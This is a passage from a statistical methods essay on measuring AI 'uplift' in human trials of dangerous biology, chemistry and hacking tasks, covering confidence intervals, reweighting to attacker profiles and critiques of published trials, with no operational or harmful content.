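Another remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for error in the estimated variance. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the variance. It is 2.02 for 38 degrees of freedom and 12.7 for one. Remiro-Azócar suggests a t-distribution when ESS is small but calls the choice of degrees of freedom an open question.

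Rothe proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals for estimates that combine the averages of separate groups, as the transported estimate does. The conservative method multiplies each group's variance by a factor based on that group's size minus one, which can make an interval up to 6.5 times as wide as the usual one. The other method uses Welch's approximation, which computes the degrees of freedom from the group sizes and variances. According to Rothe, earlier research found this approximation accurate for two-group comparisons with as few as four people in the smaller group.

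Rothe derived these intervals for continuous outcomes with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, where two people almost never have the same result. With pass-or-fail results, the intervals can be absurd. In the original invented trial, the conservative interval is 32 points plus or minus 381, although uplift must be between −100 and 100. In the variant where both near-threshold people with AI succeed, it is 62 plus or minus 11, because their estimated variance is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any number. Welch's formula gives the variant about 34 degrees of freedom, all from the novices.

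Even with continuous outcomes, the choice of method matters for very small groups. *Revisiting the Behrens-Fisher Problem* (2026) compares intervals for the difference between two group averages. In small groups of unequal size, Welch's interval contained the true difference too rarely, while Hsu's interval, which bases its multiplier on the smaller group, kept at least 95% coverage. An uplift trial could use these methods if it measured outcomes with a graded score instead of pass or fail.

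### Bootstrapping

The sandwich calculation above treats the weights as known, although the analyst estimated them from the sample. Textbook theory suggests that this simplification is safe. For example, *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* (Williamson, Forbes and White, 2013) shows that estimating the weights makes the adjusted estimate from a large randomized trial more precise, so ignoring the estimation of the weights makes the standard error too large.

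In *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses*, Zhang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that this theory can fail in smaller samples. They simulated nonrandomized studies of 100 to 1,000 people with yes-or-no outcomes. Treating the weights as fixed often made the intervals too narrow, and a sandwich formula that accounted for estimating the weights did even worse. When only 10% of people received the treatment, coverage of the sandwich intervals was often below 85%, even with 1,000 people. Adding a correct outcome model lowered their coverage further in small samples.

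The most reliable method in those simulations was a bootstrap that re-estimated the weights in every resample and used the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. Its coverage was above 95% in small samples and approached 95% as they grew. However, Zhang, O'Brien and colleagues left out the scenarios in which the model for the weights failed most often, such as samples of 100 with 10 or 20 treated people. An uplift trial with 20 people per arm is more like those scenarios than the ones they tested.

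In the invented trial, about 12% of resamples of an arm contain no near-threshold participants, and in 23% of resamples of the whole trial at least one arm has none. The analyst cannot calculate the near-threshold weight in these resamples, so the interval depends on how the software handles them. In the variant with an uplift of 62 points, discarding them gives an interval of about 52 to 73 points. If the software instead gives novices all the weight in an arm without near-threshold participants, the lower limit falls below 10 points, because some resamples then compare novices with AI to a mostly near-threshold group without AI.

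Resampling separately within each arm keeps the arm sizes constant but does not prevent failed resamples. Preventing them requires resampling near-threshold people and novices separately in each arm. Even then, if both people in a near-threshold pair succeeded, every resample of that pair also contains two successes, so the standard error is again about 5 points. Averaged over a pair's possible results, the bootstrap variance of its success rate is only half the true variance.

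### Randomization tests

A randomization test avoids estimating a variance. It starts from the hypothesis that AI changed nobody's result, so each person would have had the same success or failure in either arm. The analyst keeps the results fixed, reassigns people to the arms in every way the original procedure allowed, and counts how often the weighted difference is at least as large as the one observed.

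If the researchers had randomized near-threshold people and novices separately, there would have been six ways to choose two of the four near-threshold people for the AI arm, only one of which puts both successes there. To match the observed uplift of 62 points, a reassignment must also put at least four of the seven successful novices in the AI arm, as the trial did, and half of the reassignments do. The probability of an uplift of 62 points or more is therefore 1/6 × 1/2, or 8.3%. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to 17%.

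With the sandwich standard error, an estimate of 62 points is 4.1 standard errors from zero. A normal distribution would produce a value at least that far from zero about once in 24,000 trials. The randomization test gives a very different result, which shows how much of this apparent certainty comes from the normal approximation and the small estimated variance.

Under this test, the most extreme result possible among near-threshold people has a probability of 1/6 with two per arm, 1/20 with three, and 1/70 with four. A trial therefore needs to recruit at least four near-threshold people per arm for their results alone to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

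If the researchers randomized everyone together, some reassignments in the randomization test would leave an arm with no near-threshold people, so the analysis plan needs a rule for those cases. More fundamentally, the test can show that AI probably affected someone in the trial, but it does not measure how large the uplift is among attackers. Getting a confidence interval from the test requires further assumptions about how AI changes individual results.

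### Exact and Bayesian intervals for the sparse group

An exact binomial interval contains all the success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count, and it needs no normal approximation. A 97.5% interval runs from 11% to 100% for two successes out of two, and from 0% to 89% for none out of two. Together, these intervals have at least 95% joint coverage and allow a near-threshold uplift anywhere from −78 to 100 points. Even if the novices' uplift were known to be 5.6 points, the transported uplift could be anywhere from −44 to 62 points.

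This interval is conservative by design, and other methods give narrower ones. But the estimate of 62 points is correctly at the top of its range, because near-threshold people cannot gain more than 100 points. The sandwich interval is symmetric around the estimate and extends up to 92 points. A value that high would require an uplift of about 80 points among the novices, which is clearly inconsistent with their results.

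A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the trial, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, two successes out of two give an average estimate of 75%, and no successes out of two give 25%. Applying the same prior to the novices gives a transported uplift of 32 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 60.

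The prior strongly affects the estimate because the near-threshold groups are so small. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more probability on success rates close to 0% or 100% and gives an estimate of 42 points. A prior based on earlier trials of similar tasks would be easier to defend than either, if the researchers choose it before seeing the results and report how much it changes the estimate.

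Analysts should model each group's success rate directly, as in this calculation, rather than multiply each person's contribution to a Bayesian model by a weight. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) found that intervals from such weighted models could be too narrow. A sandwich correction usually helped, but coverage remained below the intended 90% when the weights were estimated.

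### Teams and repeated tasks

When researchers randomize teams, they have to compute the standard error with each team as one unit, as they do for the ESS. A cluster-robust sandwich formula does this by adding the weighted differences within each team and then squaring each team's total. Successes and failures that teammates share then increase the estimated variance, as they should.

In the earlier team example, each arm has six teams of four, and one near-threshold team per arm has 60% of the weight. Assuming the largest possible variance, the standard error is

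$$\sqrt{2\times 0.25\left[\frac{0.6^2}{1}+\frac{0.4^2}{5}\right]}\approx 0.44,$$

or 44 points. An analyst who treated the 24 people in each arm as independent would get 22 points. If members of a team succeed or fail together only some of the time, the right figure is between the two. With a correlation of 0.5 between teammates' results, for example, it is about 35 points.

When each arm has only one near-threshold team, the data cannot show how much such teams vary. The within-group formula is undefined if it divides by the number of teams minus one, and it gives zero otherwise. The cluster-robust formula still produces a number, but that number contains no information about how another near-threshold team would have performed. A bootstrap has to resample whole teams, and a third of its resamples of an arm would leave out the near-threshold team.

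The same rule applies when participants attempt several tasks. Someone who is unusually skilled or motivated is likely to do better on all of them, so two near-threshold people who attempt ten tasks each provide less information than 20 people who attempt one each. The analyst should cluster the results by person, or by team if teams do the tasks together.

### Uncertainty about the attacker profile

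All the standard errors above take the threat model as given. They describe how the estimate would vary with different participants if 60% of attackers were near-threshold. They don't cover the possibility that the true share is 40% or 80%. In the variant with an uplift of 62 points, changing that share has a large effect:

| Near-threshold share of attackers | Estimated uplift | Standard error with the largest possible variance |
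|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43 | 22 |
| 60% | 62 | 31 |
| 80% | 81 | 40 |

Recruiting more participants would reduce the numbers in the last column but would not help the analyst choose between the rows.

A bootstrap can appear to include this uncertainty if it also resamples the generated attacker profiles. With 1,000 profiles, the near-threshold share would vary by about 1.5 percentage points between resamples, but that figure depends on the number of profiles, which is arbitrary.

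The analyst could instead ask experts for a range of plausible shares and combine their uncertainty with the sampling error. If their uncertainty about the share had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the total standard error in the variant would rise from 31 to 34 points. Readers could conclude from that small increase that the threat model hardly matters. It seems better to report a separate estimate and interval for each plausible share, so readers who disagree with the experts can use the results for a different share.

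Standard errors also leave out the error from applying the participants' results to people unlike any of them. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) assumes a limit on how quickly the treatment effect can change as covariates change, then widens the interval to allow for the largest resulting bias. In its simulations, the wider intervals kept their coverage as overlap got worse, while intervals based only on the region with good overlap did not. An uplift trial could use the same approach for attackers who are more skilled than any volunteer, but experts would have to set the limit, and the width of the interval would depend on their judgment.

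## What the arithmetic implies for published uplift trials

Recent uplift trials by the research organization Active Site, Los Alamos National Laboratory, RAND and the AI company Anthropic had between 10 and 157 participants. The Active Site paper, the Los Alamos results, RAND's summary of its trial and Anthropic's accounts of its expert trials don't include a transported estimate, the distribution of participants' weights or an ESS. The ESS figures below are therefore illustrations. They assume that 60% of attackers have a certain trait, like the near-threshold share in the invented trial, and ignore all other differences between participants and attackers.

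### Nine completers among 153 novices

Hong and colleagues at Active Site ran their trial over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with either the internet or the internet plus AI models from three companies. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the estimated uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

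However an analyst weights this trial, the completion rates come from nine people. The paper has baseline tables covering demographics, education, field of study, biology experience, attitudes to AI and some personality measures. The tables do not show which backgrounds the nine completers had, so readers cannot reweight the main result themselves. But they can calculate an illustrative ESS from the education table, which covers 74 people with AI and 72 without it:

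| Assumed trait of 60% of attackers | People with AI who have it | People without AI who have it | ESS with AI | ESS without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 15 | 7 | 37 | 19 |
| Master's degree | 3 | 4 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Doctorate | 0 | 0 | No estimate | No estimate |

Education is a crude measure of laboratory skill, but the table shows that a trial of 153 people can include very few relevant ones. If 60% of attackers had a master's degree, each of the three participants in the AI arm with a master's would have 20% of that arm's weight. Assuming all nine completers reported their education, the transported uplift would be about −1 point if none of them had a master's, 19 points if only one completer with AI had one, and −15 points if only one completer without AI did.

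The first row also shows a chance imbalance. Twelve people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the group without AI. A split at least that uneven happens about 3.5% of the time, although a trial that measures many characteristics will probably have a few such splits. The researchers stratified the randomization by morning or afternoon session for logistical reasons. Stratifying by skill would have helped more with reweighting.

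Cell culture, one of the core tasks, had many more successes: 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that uplift on this task varied with biology experience, AI experience or nonverbal reasoning. However, the participants had little biology experience, averaging about 5 on a 30-point scale. The odds ratio for AI was multiplied by an estimated 0.68 for each standard deviation of extra experience (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36). If that trend continued to a score of about 19, three standard deviations above the average, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 1/25 to 2.5 times its value for the average participant. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether AI helps experienced people more.

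The paper also reports an "out-of-sample" estimate, which is easy to mistake for a transported one. A model that pools all five tasks predicts that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) for new participants and a new task similar to those in the trial. The estimate does not adjust for a population with a different mix of skills.

### Trials with a few people per group

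In the Los Alamos pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task to ten laboratory employees without hands-on biology experience, five per arm. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it, an uplift of 40 percentage points.

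After a second attempt, four of the five participants with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the total without AI as three of five, but the successes it describes across the two attempts add up to two. Uplift is therefore either 20 or 40 percentage points, depending on how one person's result is counted. If one person in each arm had a trait shared by 60% of attackers, ESS would be 2.5 per arm, and that person's result would change the arm's weighted success rate by 60 points. Participants also received expert help when they were stuck, which makes the results harder to apply to attackers working alone.

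Anthropic's expert trials have similarly small groups. In April 2026, Anthropic described a virology trial in the system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. PhD-level biologists without weapons or defense expertise had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol. Six used only the internet, 10 used an older model and 12 used Mythos Preview, which makes 28 participants, assuming nobody took part twice. A total of 33 would also include five runs in which the model worked without a person.

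The graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. The average was 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older model, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, so on a pass-or-fail measure of completeness, the success rate would be zero in every group under any weights. Reweighting could only be useful for the graded scores.

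If one in six participants had hands-on experience with similar viruses, and 60% of attackers did, ESS would be 5.1 in the Mythos Preview group and 2.6 in the internet-only group, where one person would have 60% of the weight. Adding the 11 internet-only participants from an earlier Anthropic trial would nearly triple the comparison group, but they had four days to finish instead of three, and Anthropic notes that such differences in conditions may explain some differences in results.

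Later cards describe even smaller groups. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists used Claude Mythos 5 and three used only the internet. Just two yes-or-no traits define four profiles, so weighting the group of three on those traits would leave at least one profile empty.

The June card also describes a planning exercise on a defensive problem in plant biology, which paired six PhD-level biologists, three plant disease specialists and three generalists, with AI experts. Two generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had nullified the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the generalists would take at least the top two places in 20% of such exercises. The result is therefore compatible with equality, but six teams are too few to rule out a moderate advantage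 for specialists.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably distinguish the two groups' work. Every team in both exercises had AI, so weighting the specialist and generalist results could estimate how well some population would do with AI, but not uplift.

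Larger expert trials may not come soon. Anthropic says in its September card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

### Trials with more than one skill group

RAND's hacking trial is better suited to reweighting because it recruited both novices and people with technical skills. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial, and its 157 participants took part between September 2025 and January 2026. According to RAND, AI raised the completion rate on the easiest of three attack exercises by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

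These two figures give a rough transported estimate. If 60% of attackers resemble the technical group, uplift is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 18, or about 10 points. If 80% do, it is about 8 points. Giving skilled people more weight lowers the estimate here, whereas it raises the estimate in the invented trial.

RAND's summary does not give the size of each skill group, so the ESS depends on another assumption. If each arm had about 78 people and half were technical, the ESS would be 75 per arm. If only 16 per arm were technical, it would be 40. Both are far higher than in the invented trial because the smaller group would have at least 16 people per arm instead of two.

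A person is near-threshold only for a particular task. Technical participants in this trial may already have been able to complete the easiest exercise without AI, and almost nobody completed the harder ones with or without it. We therefore can't conclude from this trial that near-threshold people gain less than beginners. To find near-threshold people, researchers would need a pretest about as hard as the trial's tasks, because a general label such as "technical" can include people well above or below the threshold.

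Weighting participants also cannot correct for a change in the AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI available in April 2026 made offensive hacking skills much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 did. Even a precise transported estimate from the RAND trial would describe attackers using the older models. The Active Site trial has the same limitation.

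A study can also include groups that an analyst cannot combine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had 57 participants. The 47 with a science or engineering background did coding tasks, and the 10 without one answered written and multiple-choice questions. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Giving one group more weight would change both the mix of people and the mix of tasks, so the analyst could not tell which change moved the estimate.

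The ten people without a science background each worked on many questions, alternately with and without AI. This removes some of the noise from differences in ability, but the sample is still only ten people, however many questions they answered.

### Why more novices cannot replace a missing group

The Active Site trial admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so its sample is a good match for a threat model about beginners. If beginners are the attackers of concern, the unweighted estimate may need little adjustment, and a larger trial would make it more precise.

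Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have more experience than the trial allowed, and that their uplift is $u$. The transported uplift is then

$$0.6\,u + 0.4\,\tau_{\text{novice}}.$$

The trial estimates $\tau_{\text{novice}}$ but not $u$, which could in principle be anywhere from −100 to 100 points. With the trial's 95% interval for novices, the transported uplift could be anywhere from −64 to 63 points. A trial with ten times as many novices and the same completion rates would narrow this range only to between −62 and 60 points.

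By contrast, adding five experienced people to each arm would give an interval of roughly plus or minus 37 points around the new estimate, even if their results had the largest possible variance. The normal approximation is poor with so few people, but the advantage over adding 1,377 novices is large enough that this doesn't change the conclusion. Experts could also narrow the range for $u$ by judgment, but the estimate would then depend mainly on that judgment and hardly at all on the number of novices.

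Experienced people are harder to recruit, which partly explains why trials so often use novices. The Active Site trial directly tested only one threat model, about novices, according to a coauthor's post published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Trials of expert teams would also need stricter oversight and a way to define success in novel research. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but the coauthor argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

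### How many people to recruit

Rearranging Kish's formula gives the number of people that a reweighted trial needs in each arm:

$$n = \text{desired ESS}\times(1+\text{CV}^2).$$

Each arm of the Active Site trial had about 76 people. If participants in a trial of that size matched attackers as poorly as those in the invented trial, the factor of 3.78 would reduce the ESS to about 20 per arm, and the trial would be as precise as one with 20 equally weighted people per arm.

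Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference they expected, which was a completion rate of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With the invented trial's weights, they would have needed about 283 people per arm to have an ESS of 75. Even without weights, their plan proved optimistic because so few people completed the tasks.

The required number falls quickly if recruiters can find more near-threshold people. This table assumes that they make up 60% of attackers and that the researchers want an ESS of 20:

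| Near-threshold share of participants | People needed per arm | Near-threshold people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 147 | 7 |
| 10% | 76 | 8 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 |
| 40% | 23 | 9 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 |

In the first four rows, each arm needs only seven to nine near-threshold people. The rows differ in how many novices the researchers enroll along with them. Screening many people with a skills test and enrolling only some of them may therefore be cheaper. If 10% of applicants are near-threshold, screening 200 should find about 20. Dividing those 20 and another 24 novices evenly between two arms gives an ESS of 20 per arm with 44 participants, instead of 152. The saving could be large when a skills test takes an hour and participation takes eight weeks.

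Without screening, 76 people per arm may not be enough. An arm of that size needs at least eight near-threshold people to reach an ESS of 20. If 10% of recruits are near-threshold, the arm has about a 50% chance of getting that many. Raising the chance to 90% for one arm takes about 116 people. A quota for near-threshold participants avoids this uncertainty.

Researchers also need to plan for dropouts. In the Active Site trial, 25 of 153 people left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks, which is sensible because dropping out may depend on whether someone has AI. This rule keeps the ESS unchanged, but it also counts a heavily weighted person who leaves for a new job as a failure. In an arm with eight near-threshold people, each such dropout could lower the success rate by 7.5 points.

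### What to report

A report with a transported estimate should show how many people it depends on. For the invented trial, the main figures fit in a short table:

| Figure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Near-threshold people who succeeded | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Novices who succeeded | 4 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| ESS | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Largest normalized weight | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unweighted success rate | 25% | 15% |
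| Weighted success rate | 39% | 7% |

The report should also give the unweighted uplift beside the transported one, and results for several caps with the attacker profile that each implies.

The raw counts are the most useful of these figures. With only two profiles, a reader can calculate the other figures from the counts and the threat model, or recalculate them with a share other than 60%. The Active Site paper has detailed tables of participants' backgrounds and of their results, but no table of core-task completion by background. Such a table would have let readers check whether the few participants who completed the core tasks were unusually experienced.

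When the weights depend on several traits or on a continuous measure, a table of counts by profile may have too many empty cells to be useful. Researchers could instead publish each participant's weight and result without the underlying traits, which would at least let outsiders check the ESS and each person's influence. They should also publish the target profile and say who chose it, on what evidence, and whether they had already seen the results.

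### Whether to publish a very imprecise estimate

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests, because participants vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail how people succeed or fail at each step. Someone who accepts this argument might report results for each group in a small trial and leave out the transported estimate.

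There is a good case for publishing results by group. "One of two near-threshold people succeeded with AI and none of two without it" contains the same evidence as the 32-point estimate, but nobody would mistake it for a precise measurement. The 32-point figure can easily appear in a summary or news story without its interval. It also combines the trial's results with an assumption about attackers, and readers who see only the total cannot separate the two. If the threat model is secret, results by group also let officials apply their own weights privately.

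But leaving out the transported estimate can falsely reassure readers. With the largest possible variance, the unweighted estimate of 10 points has a 95% interval from about −21 to 41, while the transported estimate of 32 points has one from about −28 to 92. A reader who saw only the first interval might conclude that the trial had ruled out an uplift of 60 points, but it has not ruled that out for the attackers in the threat model.

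The Active Site result could be misread in the same way. Hong and colleagues present their upper limit of a 2.6-fold improvement as a baseline for policy discussions, but caution that the results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. The limit applies to novices using mid-2025 models. An interval transported to more experienced attackers would be much wider or impossible to calculate, and reporting that would make the caution harder to overlook.

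Imprecise estimates can also become useful when researchers combine them. Ten independent trials with a standard error of 31 points each would have a combined standard error of about 10. This works only if the trials measure the same thing, but the ones described above differ in their tasks, models and participants. If researchers publish only the estimates that look alarming or reassuring, the average of the published results will be biased, however many trials there are.

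A reasonable compromise is to always publish the group results and to decide before the trial whether to publish a transported estimate too. If the researchers have promised one, they should publish it even if it is very imprecise, but include the interval and the counts behind it wherever the number appears. For the invented trial, the summary should lead with the four near-threshold participants and their results, and the 32 points should appear only in the detailed tables. If an arm has nobody from a group that makes up a large share of attackers, the researchers should not publish a transported estimate as a trial result. They can still publish a range showing how the answer depends on the missing group's uplift.
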